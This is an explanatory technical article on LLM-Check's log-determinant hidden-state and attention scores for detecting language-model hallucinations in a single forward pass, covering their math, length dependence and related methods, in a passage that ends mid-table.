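# Log-determinant scores from token hidden states and attention maps for detecting hallucinations in a single forward pass

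## What are the hidden score and the attention score, and where do they come from?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes hallucinate, meaning they write fluent text that is false or goes beyond the document they are supposed to summarise. Hallucinations are much harder for a program to detect when it has only the question and one finished answer, with no database to consult or other answers to compare. The hidden score and the attention score are two methods for this case. Each condenses a language model's internal values, as it processes the answer once, into a single number, and neither needs any training. *LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, 2024) proposed both at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

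In their conference slides, Sriramanan and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a question about notable alumni of Monta Vista High School in Cupertino, California. Claude 3 Sonnet listed Kamala Harris as a 1981 graduate. Harris did not go there, but the entry has the same form and assured tone as the others in the list. Four of the five models in the slides failed on this question.

The usual methods for detecting hallucinations all have drawbacks. Retrieval systems check an answer against documents, so they can only be as good as the documents and the search. Consistency methods ask the model the same question several more times and look for disagreement. This multiplies the computation, and as Sriramanan and colleagues point out, a model often repeats the same mistake. Classifiers trained on a model's internal values need labelled examples of true and false text.

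### What a model computes for each token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Llama-2, an open model from Meta, splits "Allosaurus" into "All", "osa" and "urus". The transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of d numbers, and revises that vector in a stack of layers. The vector after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer, so a text of m tokens has m hidden states at every layer. The original transformer had six layers and a d of 512, while the version of Llama-2 in most of the LLM-Check experiments has 32 layers.

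*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as two additions to a running total. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms each token's vector on its own. Sriramanan and colleagues built no separate score on the feed-forward step because tokens interact only in the attention step.

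The attention step consists of several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head scores how well that token matches itself and each earlier token. The softmax function turns these pre-softmax scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head uses the weights to average the information at those positions. Later tokens get no weight, because the model has to predict every token from what comes before it. A causal mask enforces this by setting their pre-softmax scores to minus infinity, which the softmax converts to zero.

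The weights of one head form a square table, the attention map. For a text of three tokens it might look like this (the numbers are invented):

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.7&0.3&0\\0.5&0.3&0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row belongs to one token and sums to one. The first token can attend only to itself, so its entry is always 1. The diagonal entries, here 1, 0.3 and 0.2, are the self-attention weights, meaning each token's weight on itself. Many papers use "attention score" for the value before the softmax, but LLM-Check computes its attention score from the weights after the softmax.

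A model normally writes an answer one token at a time. If the answer already exists, one can feed the prompt and answer through the model in a single pass, which is called teacher forcing. Later tokens cannot influence earlier ones, so this pass produces the same hidden states and attention maps that the model would have had while writing the answer.

The answer can also come from a source other than the model that processes it. If GPT-4 wrote the answer, its internal states aren't available, but an open model can process the text as a proxy. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, ran answers they had assembled from templates through a model and treated the resulting states as a fair stand-in for those of a natural hallucination.

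### Area, volume and the log-determinant

Two arrows that start from the same point span a parallelogram, whose area depends on their lengths and the angle between them. If both arrows have length 1, the area is 1 when they are at a right angle, 0.5 when they are 30 degrees apart, and zero when they point the same way. Three arrows span a slanted box with a volume, and volume can be defined similarly for any number of arrows in a space with enough dimensions.

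The determinant of a square matrix is, apart from its sign, the volume that its columns span. The m hidden states have d numbers each, so they rarely form a square matrix. Their Gram matrix, the m-by-m table of inner products between them, is always square. Its determinant is the squared volume that the hidden states span. For the two arrows at 30 degrees, the Gram matrix has ones on the diagonal and about 0.87 off it. Its determinant is 0.25, the square of 0.5.

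An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it does not turn, and the determinant is the product of all the eigenvalues. In the example, the eigenvalues are about 1.87 and 0.13. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix of any shape stretches a set of perpendicular directions. The squares of the nonzero singular values of the hidden-state matrix are the nonzero eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, so either can be used. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which keeps the arithmetic manageable when m is in the hundreds. For vectors of fixed length, the log-determinant falls as they come closer to pointing the same way, because the box becomes flatter.

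### From ten answers to one

The log-determinant was first used in hallucination detection to measure disagreement among a model's answers. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) samples ten answers to each question and represents the meaning of each with one vector, the hidden state of its last token at a middle layer. It centres these vectors, forms their ten-by-ten covariance matrix (a Gram matrix of the centred vectors), and adds 0.001 to each diagonal entry to keep the determinant from being zero. The log-determinant divided by ten is the EigenScore. The vectors nearly coincide when the model has learned the answer, which gives a low score, and spread out when it is guessing, which gives a higher one.

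The measure also has a basis in information theory. For data that follow a Gaussian distribution, the log-determinant of the covariance matrix determines, up to a constant, the entropy, which measures how spread out the data are. Zhouyin and Liu (2021) used this fact to build an entropy estimator for neural networks in *Understanding Neural Networks with Logarithm Determinant Entropy Estimator*. Chen and colleagues cite them and interpret the EigenScore as the entropy of the answers in the space of meanings. The EigenScore fails to detect an error when the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, so they added a step that clips extreme internal values in the hope of reducing the model's overconfidence.

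Sriramanan and colleagues kept the log-determinant but had each vector represent one of the m tokens in a single text, prompt and answer together. The hidden score is the log-determinant of the Gram matrix of the token hidden states at one layer, divided by m. The attention score is the log-determinant of an attention map divided by m, then summed or averaged over heads. In a causal model, this amounts to the average logarithm of the attention weights from each token to itself. Yeats and colleagues informally describe the attention score as a measure of how much each token attends to itself.

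Although the formula is shared, the EigenScore is computed for a batch of answers to a question, so it can't show which of the ten is wrong. The hidden score and the attention score are each computed for a single text, so they suit someone who has only one answer to check. The number of tokens also varies from text to text, whereas the experimenter fixes the number of sampled answers, so dividing by length now affects how scores compare.

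More importantly, spread among the tokens of one answer doesn't mean the same thing as spread among several answers. Ten answers to one factual question should agree, so it is a bad sign if they scatter. But the tokens of a good sentence should differ, because words like "The", "Late" and "Jurassic" do different jobs, and a text whose tokens all had similar hidden states would probably be repetitive. Both scores therefore need a justification other than the entropy argument behind the EigenScore, which gives no reason to expect a false answer to have a larger token volume than a true one. That argument applies even less to the attention score, since an attention map is not a covariance matrix.

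### Thresholds and measures of success

LLM-Check can use either the hidden score or the attention score, and classifies a text as a hallucination if that score reaches a chosen threshold. Yeats and colleagues also report that higher values of each score are associated with hallucination.

The performance of such a rule depends on the threshold, so evaluations usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random hallucinated answer scores higher than a random correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Some papers, including LLM-Check, report it as a percentage.

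The AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use. Someone who has to act on the alarms will care most about the range where false alarms are rare, and a detector with a respectable AUROC can still do poorly there. The true-positive rate at a 5% false-positive rate measures performance in that range. It is the share of hallucinated answers the detector flags when the threshold is set so that it flags only 5% of correct ones. With 1,000 correct and 1,000 hallucinated answers, a rate of 15% means the detector catches 150 hallucinations and raises 50 false alarms. Random guessing would achieve 5%.

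### Why a false answer might leave a trace

Sriramanan and colleagues note that when a model gets a question wrong, asking it the same question many times produces some answers without the error. The model has evidently learned the truth in training and can produce it, though less often than one would like. Their slides add that a model can't revise a token once it has picked it, and continues with likely text from there. An unlucky choice early in a sentence can thus commit the model to a falsehood that conflicts with what it has learned. They look for signs of error inside a single answer because they hypothesize that the model is sensitive to this conflict and that the sensitivity shows in its hidden states and attention maps.

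The premise seems sound for many questions, but the step from it to the scores is much more speculative. If a model sometimes gives the right answer, that answer must have some probability, but processing the wrong answer still may not noticeably change the self-attention weights or the volume of the hidden states.

Even if the hypothesis is true, its reach is also limited. Sriramanan and colleagues say that detection from a single answer without references relies on the training data having covered the topic reasonably well. When a proxy model scores the answer, the relevant training data is the proxy's. If GPT-4 gets an obscure date wrong and that date never appeared in a small open model's training data, there is no reason to expect the small model's internals to reflect the error.

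In *D-Score*, Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026) build this limit into their definitions. They separate false claims that the model's internal state marks as doubtful from false claims for which the model lacks the information, and they intend their method only for the first kind. Their detector also works on the hidden states of one text, but it counts the singular values within a fixed factor of the largest.

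*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that fits the hypothesis less well. They put 12,293 factual questions to Llama-3-8B and sorted its errors by blocking attention from the tokens naming the subject and measuring how much the model's prediction changed. A large change meant that the error drew on a strong learned association with the subject, as in the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city often mentioned with him. There were 1,406 errors of this sort and 7,381 without such an association. Existing detectors had AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93 on the errors without an association, but only about 0.48 to 0.69 on the association-driven errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, regardless of whether what it recalls is true.

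If that also holds for log-determinants, it weakens the hypothesis where it should be strongest, because the LLM-Check argument depends on the model knowing the subject. Association-driven errors were most common on popular subjects, where they made up 14% of all answers, compared with 1% for the least popular ones. The Obama error is a well-documented falsehood, but inside the model it can look much like a correct recollection.

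The hypothesis also does not settle whether falsehood should raise or lower the scores. A model might be sensitive to falsehood and respond with a smaller volume. Raimondi and colleagues argue for more spread, because a model processing a claim that contradicts its knowledge may have to represent both the claim and the counter-evidence, which takes up more directions. They concede that a true but complicated text could have the same effect.

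*LLM-Check* uses observed examples to support treating high scores as a sign of hallucination, but at least one later paper treats low scores as the warning sign. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) applies versions of both scores to models that write out long chains of reasoning. In its interpretation, high self-attention suggests that a model is building steadily on its previous inference, and a larger hidden score suggests richer and more orderly representations.

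Both explanations are plausible, so the score's direction has to come from data. Reversing it turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3. If an evaluation picks the direction after seeing the labels, its AUROC can never fall below 0.5, even if the score is useless.

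## What does the log-determinant of the hidden-state Gram matrix measure?

The hidden score depends on a text only through the norms of its token hidden states and the angles between them. A false statement can change the score only by changing these norms and angles, which also vary for many other reasons. The formula shows which changes affect the score most.

Place the m hidden states from one layer side by side as the columns of a matrix H, which then has d rows. The Gram matrix is $G=H^\top H$. With $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_m$ for the singular values of H, Sriramanan and colleagues define the hidden score as

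$$\text{hidden score}=\frac{1}{m}\log\det G=\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\sigma_i$$

The logarithms are natural. Since det G is a squared volume, the score is also 2/m times the logarithm of the volume that the hidden states span, which is roughly how Yeats and colleagues interpret it. If the score is s, an m-dimensional cube with the same volume as the box has edges of length $e^{s/2}$, so the score is a typical edge length on a logarithmic scale.

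The formula uses only the singular values, so rotating all the hidden states together doesn't change the score. If a model represented doubt along one direction and an unrelated topic along another, the formula would treat the two directions alike. A classifier trained on labelled examples could learn to detect doubt from the first direction.

### The contribution of each token

The area of a parallelogram is its base times its height, and the volume of a slanted box is the area of its base times its height. The same rule works in any number of dimensions. Each new arrow multiplies the volume by its distance from the span of the earlier arrows, which is the set of all points that can be reached by adding scaled copies of them.

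Let $r_k$ be this distance for token k, with $r_1$ simply the size of the first hidden state. The volume is then the product of all the $r_k$, and

$$\text{hidden score}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\log r_k^2$$

This is the Gram-Schmidt construction from linear algebra. The distances $r_k$ are also the diagonal entries of L in the Cholesky factorisation $G = LL^\top$, where L has zeros above its diagonal. For the two arrows of length 1 at 30 degrees, the distances are 1 and 0.5, and their product is the area, 0.5.

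A token therefore contributes according to the part of its hidden state that no weighted sum of the earlier hidden states can reproduce. This gives a low score to repetitive text and to text whose hidden states follow a pattern set by the earlier ones. Such text is predictable only in a geometric sense, since a word to which the model gave a low probability can still have a hidden state close to the span of the earlier ones. An exact copy of an earlier hidden state would have a distance of zero from that span and send the score to minus infinity. That should be rare in the middle layers of a model, because a repeated word has a different context and so normally a different hidden state.

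Listing the tokens in another order would change their individual contributions but not the sum. The natural order is useful because in a causal model the answer can't affect the prompt's hidden states, so two answers to the same prompt have identical prompt contributions. The scores of the two answers differ only because of the answer tokens and the m in the denominator.

When the prompt is long, the answer has little influence on the hidden score. Suppose the prompt has 1,000 tokens and the answer has 100. If every $r_k$ in the answer grows by 28%, each $\log r_k^2$ rises by 0.5, but the hidden score rises by only 0.045.

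### Size and direction

The size of a vector is its norm. One can separate the norms from the angles by dividing each hidden state by its norm and collecting the cosines of the angles between them in a table C:

$$\text{hidden score}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\log\lVert h_k\rVert^2+\frac{1}{m}\log\det C$$

The first term is the average log squared norm of the hidden states. The second depends only on their directions, and it is zero when they are all perpendicular to each other and negative otherwise.

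With two tokens of norm 1 and cosine $c$, the determinant is $1-c^2$, and the score is half its log. The score is about −0.83 at a cosine of 0.9 (an angle of about 26 degrees) and about −0.14 at a cosine of 0.5 (60 degrees). Widening the angle from 26 to 60 degrees therefore adds 0.69, the same as making both vectors 41% longer. Widening it from 26 degrees to a right angle, where the score is highest for these norms, adds 0.83. Doubling both norms adds more, log 4 or about 1.39, whatever the angle, and doubling every norm in a text of any length adds the same amount.

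A larger volume may therefore just mean larger vectors. Yeats and colleagues say that hallucinations are associated with larger volumes, "indicating a more diffuse representation", but to conclude that the hidden states point in more varied directions, one would have to show that the second term rises, or hold the norms fixed. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026), which follows the hidden states of a fixed set of texts, rescales every token vector to the same norm. If this were done before computing the hidden score, the score would depend only on the angles between the vectors, apart from a constant.

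The norms may carry information about errors, so they may be worth keeping in a detector. But because the hidden score depends on the norms as well as the spread of the hidden states, its success would not by itself be evidence that spread helps detect hallucinations.

### Why the faintest directions matter so much

Because the hidden score is a sum of logarithms, halving the smallest singular value lowers it by exactly as much as halving the largest. The score is far more sensitive to absolute changes in small values. Adding 0.001 to an eigenvalue of 1,000 raises its logarithm by a millionth, while adding 0.001 to an eigenvalue of 0.001 raises it by 0.69.

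*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* also tracks the number of leading directions that hold 95% of the total variance. Suppose that for a text of 200 tokens, 10 directions hold 95% of the sum of the eigenvalues of G. Then only 10 of the 200 terms in the hidden score come from those directions, and the other 190 come from the directions that hold the remaining 5%.

This could be an advantage if hidden states encode a model's uncertainty only weakly, since a weak signal can still change a small eigenvalue by a large factor. But rounding errors and minor differences in wording can do the same. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) examines the smallest eigenvalues of such spectra and computes them in 64-bit arithmetic, which would make sense for the hidden score too.

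### Dividing by the number of tokens

Sriramanan and colleagues divide by m to remove the "explicit dependence on input-length", but an implicit dependence remains. As a text goes on, the span of the earlier tokens grows, so a new token has less room to differ from all of them.

The hidden score changes with the number of tokens even when the norms and angles stay the same. If every hidden state has a norm of 1 and every pair has a cosine of 0.5, the score is −0.14 for two tokens, −0.45 for ten and −0.65 for a hundred, and it approaches −0.69 as the text gets longer. The first token contributes zero and the second contributes log 0.75, but later tokens each contribute close to log 0.5, and in a long text they make up nearly all of the average.

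This effect alone would tend to give hallucinated answers higher scores if they were shorter than the correct answers in a dataset, and would make them harder to detect if they were longer. Real hidden states have much less regular angles, so the size of the effect has to be measured, but we can't assume that dividing by m removes it.

### When the determinant is zero

If the token vectors all lie in a space with fewer dimensions than there are tokens, the box they span has no volume, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. This always happens when there are more tokens than hidden-state dimensions. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) notes that the rank of a Gram matrix, meaning its number of nonzero eigenvalues, is at most the smaller of those two numbers. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 has 4,096 dimensions, so a zero determinant is guaranteed only above 4,096 tokens.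 Few questions and answers are that long, but long source documents can easily be, if the model accepts them. A program that adds up the logarithms of only the d singular values that exist, where d is the number of dimensions, will still return a finite number, but that number is not the log-determinant of G and can't be compared with the scores of shorter texts.

Centring also makes the determinant zero if one subtracts the average of the m hidden states, as statisticians normally do. The centred hidden states then add up to zero, so the last one is minus the sum of the others. It therefore lies in their span, at distance zero, which makes the determinant zero for every text. One could drop the zero eigenvalue and average the other m − 1 logarithms. In the example of 100 tokens with cosines of 0.5, this would change the score only from −0.65 to −0.69, because the subtraction removes a single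 large direction that all the tokens share.

Chen and colleagues instead centre each vector separately in their EigenScore formula, subtracting the average of its own d numbers. LayerNorm, a normalisation step in many transformers, makes the same subtraction. It removes the one direction in which all d numbers are equal, which leaves d − 1 dimensions and normally doesn't make the determinant zero. Sriramanan and colleagues tried the centring from INSIDE on the hidden score and saw no noticeable difference. Removing one direction in 4,096 should have little effect, so the result isn't evidence about subtracting the average token.

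Chen and colleagues add a regularisation constant α of 0.001 to the diagonal, which raises every eigenvalue by α. An eigenvalue far below α therefore contributes about log α, or −6.9, whatever its true value. If the model gives ten identical answers, nine of the ten eigenvalues are zero before regularisation, so nine of the ten terms in the EigenScore equal −6.9. With an α of one millionth, the score would be lower by 6.2.

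The regulariser α does limited harm to the EigenScore because the EigenScore always uses ten answers. A regularised hidden score would partly count the directions with eigenvalues below α, with a penalty of log α for each, and their number would vary with the text. It would also depend on the norms of the hidden states, since larger hidden states raise more eigenvalues above α. The formula in *LLM-Check* has no regulariser.

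Some programs set a minimum singular value instead. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, computes the EigenScore with the same α of 0.001 and then replaces any singular value below $10^{-12}$ with $10^{-12}$. The minimum has no effect there because α has already raised every value above it. In a hidden score without a regulariser, one singular value of zero would add 2 log $10^{-12}$, or −55, to the sum, lowering the score of a 200-token text by 0.28. *OpenHalDet* also uses base-10 logarithms, so its values are smaller than natural-log scores by a factor of 2.3.

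### Three alternatives that ignore overall size

Several other measures use the same eigenvalues but don't change when one multiplies all the hidden states by a constant. Matrix entropy divides each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of G by their sum, which gives shares $q_i$ that add up to one, and computes the Shannon entropy of the shares:

$$S_1=-\sum_i q_i\log q_i,\qquad q_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}$$

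Matrix entropy is zero when one direction accounts for the total size of the hidden states, and log m when all m directions contribute equally. Skean and colleagues use it to study how much each layer compresses a text. Matrix entropy does not depend on the total size itself, and directions with a tiny share of it add almost nothing to the entropy.

Medina, Isufaj and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs*, use the order-2 Rényi entropy of the same shares:

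$$S_2=-\log\sum_i q_i^2=-\log\frac{\lVert G\rVert_F^2}{(\operatorname{tr}G)^2}$$

Here $\lVert G\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of G and tr G is the sum of its diagonal, so no one has to compute the eigenvalues. Squaring the shares makes the faint directions count for even less than in matrix entropy. Medina and colleagues take only the tokens of the response, divide by the logarithm of their number, which is the largest value $S_2$ can have, and average over all layers. (Their text gives the divisor as one plus the logarithm, but their final formula has the logarithm alone.)

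Raimondi and colleagues' D-Score counts the singular values that are at least $\sigma_1/\tau$, where $\sigma_1$ is the largest and τ is a constant above 1 that the user picks. It discards the total size and everything below the cutoff, and it counts every value above it equally.

These measures can rank the spread of two texts differently. The table compares them on four invented sets of eigenvalues, each for a four-token text.

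| Eigenvalues of G | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Order-2 Rényi entropy | D-Score (τ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 4 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 4 |
| 13, 1, 1, 1 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 5, 5, 5, 0.01 | 0.06 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 3 |

The second row is the first with every norm doubled, and only the hidden score changes. In the last two rows, the hidden score ranks the text with one dominant direction above the text with three equal directions and one faint one, while the other measures rank them the opposite way. The D-Score is also sensitive to τ. At τ = 4, the third row would have a D-Score of 4 instead of 1.

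A single oversized token can distort a measure even if the measure ignores overall size. According to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), the marker that opens a text develops enormous values in the middle layers, which is the main cause of the low matrix entropy there. If the first of 200 perpendicular hidden states of norm 1 is made 100 times larger, matrix entropy falls from 5.30 to 0.20, the order-2 Rényi entropy falls from 5.30 to 0.04, and the D-Score falls from 200 to 1 for any τ below 100. The hidden score rises by only 0.046. Medina and colleagues avoid much of the problem by leaving out the prompt, which contains the opening marker. For measures of the whole text, the log-determinant is much less affected by an oversized token than the other three.

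The log-determinant can be made independent of size. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* defines an "anisotropy deficit", which compares the log-determinant of a covariance matrix with the value it would have if the same total variance were spread equally across all directions. The equivalent for the hidden score is to subtract the logarithm of the average eigenvalue. The result would still give full weight to directions with little variance, but it would be less robust, because one token with a huge hidden state raises the average eigenvalue.

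### Do false answers spread the representation?

Researchers have offered two explanations of why a false answer would have more varied hidden states. Raimondi and colleagues describe a conflict between the false claim and the model's counter-evidence. Medina and colleagues think the hidden states stay close to one direction when the model retrieves a fact it has learned well, and move through loosely related directions when it has no such fact. In their example, a model confidently gives a birth year for someone it has not reliably learned about, while its hidden states move through neighbouring concepts.

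The conflict explanation assumes the model has information that counts against the claim, while the wandering explanation assumes it lacks the information. Both predict more spread, so finding more spread would not show which is right. Neither gives much reason to expect more spread for association-driven errors like the one about Obama's birthplace, where the model has something definite to recall.

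Raimondi and colleagues support the conflict explanation with a proof about the D-Score. They write the hidden-state matrix as S + C, where S represents the text coherently and C represents the conflict. Adding C raises the D-Score by at least q if C has q singular values at or above the cutoff, none larger than the largest in S, and its singular directions are perpendicular to those of S.

The last condition is stricter than it sounds, because the proof needs C to be perpendicular to S both in the space of hidden states and in its pattern across tokens. If the conflict appears at a single token, perpendicular patterns require S to be zero at that token, so the token would carry conflict and no coherent content. More generally, no such C exists if S has as many independent directions as there are tokens. Raimondi and colleagues call the condition idealised and say that a more realistic theory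 should allow for conflict at specific positions. The proposition shows that conflict could raise the D-Score under special conditions, but it gives little reason to think that conflict usually does.

The log-determinant needs less. Add to one token's hidden state a component of size c that is perpendicular to every hidden state in the text. If that token was at distance r from the span of all the others, the hidden score rises by

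$$\frac{1}{m}\log\left(1+\frac{c^2}{r^2}\right)$$

The token can keep all its coherent content. Even a weak conflict signal can have a large effect if r is small, meaning the other tokens nearly determine this one.

But the increase is small in a text of ordinary length. With 200 tokens and c equal to r, one such token adds 0.0035 to the score, the same as making every hidden state 0.17% larger. Ten tokens that each have their own new direction add 0.035. If all ten share one new direction, they add only 0.012 in the simplest case, because the direction is no longer new after the first token. This also matters for the wandering explanation, since Medina and colleagues start from the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions. If doubt is one such concept, with one direction, even a text full of doubt need not have a much larger volume.

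True text often adds new directions too. A correct answer might list ten inventors with their countries, inventions and dates, while a false answer makes one mistaken claim about a single inventor and elaborates on it. The list moves from subject to subject, so its hidden states probably have more varied directions. If half of the 200 tokens belong to the answer and the variety makes each of their distances 10% larger, the score rises by about 0.095, almost three times the effect of ten tokens in conflict.

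Experiments on matrix entropy suggest the same. *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024) measured this entropy in Pythia 410M, a small open model, on 1,000 Wikipedia passages with randomly chosen words replaced. Replacing more tokens with one repeated token lowered the entropy of the middle layers, while replacing more with random tokens raised entropy, most of all in the first layers. Random tokens contain no claims, so this increase has nothing to do with falsehood. Similarly, Yeats and colleagues found that the hidden score fell when they repeated an answer several times with a different number each time, even though the repetitions contradicted one another.

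There is some contrary evidence. Skean and colleagues also compared matrix entropy with accuracy on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects. For Llama3-8B, higher entropy in the middle layers went with lower accuracy (correlation −0.43). This fits the idea that a model has more compact hidden states for material it has mastered. But they measured the entropy of the prompt, so it may reflect the difficulty of the question rather than the truth of any answer. Mamba2-8B, which has a different design and did barely better than guessing, showed no such relationship.

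Medina and colleagues plotted Qwen 2.5-7B's answers to trivia questions by their order-2 Rényi entropy and by how uncertain the model was about individual tokens. Wrong answers were concentrated at high Rényi entropy, including many that the model had produced with little token-level uncertainty. This supports a link between error and spread, but correct answers covered a broad range of Rényi entropy, so a high value does not prove that an answer is wrong. Medina and colleagues use Rényi entropy only to amplify token-level uncertainty, which seems sensible.

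The claim seems most plausible when the prompt contains a source document and the answer should stick to it. Hidden states for restated material may lie close to the span of the source's hidden states, while those for an invented detail may lie farther from it. Even then, the log-determinant would respond to novelty in general, so a faithful summary in new words could add more volume than a false one that copies the source and changes a single date.

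## Why does the log-determinant of a causal attention map depend only on self-attention weights?

The attention score uses much less of its matrix than the hidden score, which depends on the angles between all the hidden states in a text. In a text of 200 tokens, the causal mask leaves 20,100 weights in each attention map, but the log-determinant depends only on the 200 self-attention weights on the diagonal.

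### From the causal mask to the diagonal

In one head's attention map, the entry $a_{ij}$ is the weight that token i gives to token j. The causal mask makes this weight zero whenever j comes after i, so every entry above the diagonal is zero and the map is lower triangular.

A determinant is a sum of products, each with a plus or minus sign. Every product takes one entry from each row, and no two of its entries share a column. In a lower triangular map, all but one of these products contain a zero. The first row has its only nonzero entry in column 1, so a nonzero product has to use it. The second row has nonzero entries in columns 1 and 2, but the product already has an entry from column 1, so it has to use $a_{22}$. The third row must then supply $a_{33}$, and so on to the last row. Only the product of the diagonal entries survives, and its sign is plus because it takes the columns in their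 original order. Hence

$$\det A=a_{11}a_{22}\cdots a_{mm},\qquad \frac{1}{m}\log\det A=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log a_{ii}$$

Sriramanan and colleagues reach the same formula through the eigenvalues. A number λ is an eigenvalue of A if $\det(A-\lambda I)=0$, where I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Subtracting λI changes only the diagonal, so the matrix stays triangular and its determinant is the product of the differences $a_{ii}-\lambda$. This product is zero exactly when λ equals one of the self-attention weights, so a program can read the eigenvalues of a causal attention map directly from its diagonal.

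The other weights drop out because volume is base times height. If each row of the map is a vector in m dimensions, the first k − 1 rows span the space of the first k − 1 coordinates, and the height of row k above that space is $a_{kk}$. The row's other entries only shift the vector parallel to the base, which doesn't change the volume.

Here is a small invented example:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.6&0.4&0\\0.5&0.3&0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

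The determinant is 1 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Its logarithm is −2.53, and dividing by the number of tokens, three, gives a score of about −0.84. Now suppose the third token's row changes to (0, 0.8, 0.2), with no weight on the first token and most of it on the second. (A real softmax would give a tiny positive weight instead of the zero.) The determinant and the score stay the same, although the head now combines quite different information for the third token.

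The score therefore depends on the total attention a token gives to earlier tokens, but not on how that attention is divided among them. Each row sums to one, so the self-attention weight is one minus that total. In a summary, one token might put 80% of its weight on the source document while another token might put 80% on an invented sentence just before it, and both could have the same self-attention weight. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev et al., 2026) separately computes the share of a token's attention that goes to the prompt, which would distinguish these two tokens.

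### Why no term is positive

The first token's self-attention weight is always 1, so it contributes log 1 = 0. Every later token gives positive weight to itself and every earlier token, so its self-attention weight lies strictly between 0 and 1 and has a negative logarithm. The score is therefore negative for any text with at least two tokens, and it is close to zero only if nearly every token attends almost entirely to itself. The determinant can't be exactly zero, although a computer may round a tiny weight down to zero. By contrast, the Gram matrix of a long enough text always has a zero determinant.

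Each term also has a simple form in the pre-softmax scores $s_{ij}$. The softmax divides $e^{s_{ii}}$ by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so

$$\log a_{ii}=s_{ii}-\log\sum_{j\le i}e^{s_{ij}}$$

The second part is the log-sum-exp of the row, a soft maximum that is at least the largest score in the row and exceeds it by at most log i. Volodichev and colleagues use this form to compute the self-attention weights without storing the whole map.

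A high self-attention weight therefore means only that a token matches itself well relative to how well it matches the earlier tokens. In the example, pre-softmax scores of 0.92, 0.41 and 0 would produce the last row's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the first score rises to 1.92, the third token's self-attention weight falls from 0.2 to 0.11 and its term falls from −1.61 to −2.23, even though its score with itself is still 0.

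Raising all three scores by the same amount would change nothing. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) shows that this holds in general, even if the amount depends on the content of the row. If a false word raised all of its own pre-softmax scores equally in some head, the attention score couldn't detect that from the head's attention map.

### Longer texts tend to score lower

Suppose a head has no preferences and divides its attention evenly. Token i then gives a weight of 1/i to each of the i tokens it can see, including itself, and the score is

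$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log i=-\frac{\log(m!)}{m}$$

This comes to about −1.51 for 10 tokens, −3.64 for 100 and −5.91 for 1,000. For long texts it is close to 1 − log m, so doubling the length lowers the score by about 0.69. Dividing by m doesn't prevent this, because the terms become more negative towards the end of the text.

Sriramanan and colleagues describe the division by length as a key advantage over measures such as the negative log-likelihood, which adds up a penalty for every token. They illustrate the attention score with a true and a false text that have the same number of tokens. This keeps length from affecting the comparison, so the example can't show that the division works. They also report the same pattern for answers of different lengths.

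The problem is far worse without dividing by the number of tokens. LM-Polygraph, an open-source library of uncertainty measures, sums the logarithms and averages over heads but never does this division (*Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.attention_score*). Extending a text leaves the terms of its earlier tokens unchanged and adds only negative terms, so the sum falls. Under even attention, it is −15 for 10 tokens and −5,912 for 1,000. The library then reverses the sign, so extending a text always raises its score.

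Leaving the prompt out of the average also changes the score. The determinant of the whole map is the determinant of the prompt's block times the determinant of the answer's block, so averaging over only the answer tokens still gives a log-determinant, but of the answer's block alone. LM-Polygraph offers the option to exclude the prompt, and Volodichev and colleagues always do so to keep long prompts from dominating the average. They note that this gives a different feature from the one in *LLM-Check*, and they have not compared how well the two detect hallucinations.

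The average over answer tokens still depends on the prompt's length. A 50-token answer after a 100-token prompt occupies positions 101 to 150. Under even attention, its average is about −4.83, compared with −4.03 for the prompt and answer together. After a 1,000-token prompt, an answer of the same length would average −6.93. If answers to short and long prompts shared one threshold, the score from a head with even attention would mostly separate them by prompt length.

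With a fixed prompt, the score still depends on the length of the answer. If attention is spread evenly, going from a 50-token to a 100-token answer after a 100-token prompt lowers the score of the whole text by 0.28 and the average over answer tokens by 0.17. Making every self-attention weight in the 50-token answer 10% larger raises the score of the whole text by only 0.03. As with the hidden score, this length effect helps detection only where hallucinated answers are shorter.

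### How far real heads depart from the baseline

Real heads attend to some tokens more than others, which changes how strongly length affects the score. The table gives one token's contribution, $\log a_{ii}$, at three positions for four idealised heads.

| How the head divides its attention | Token 10 | Token 100 | Token 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
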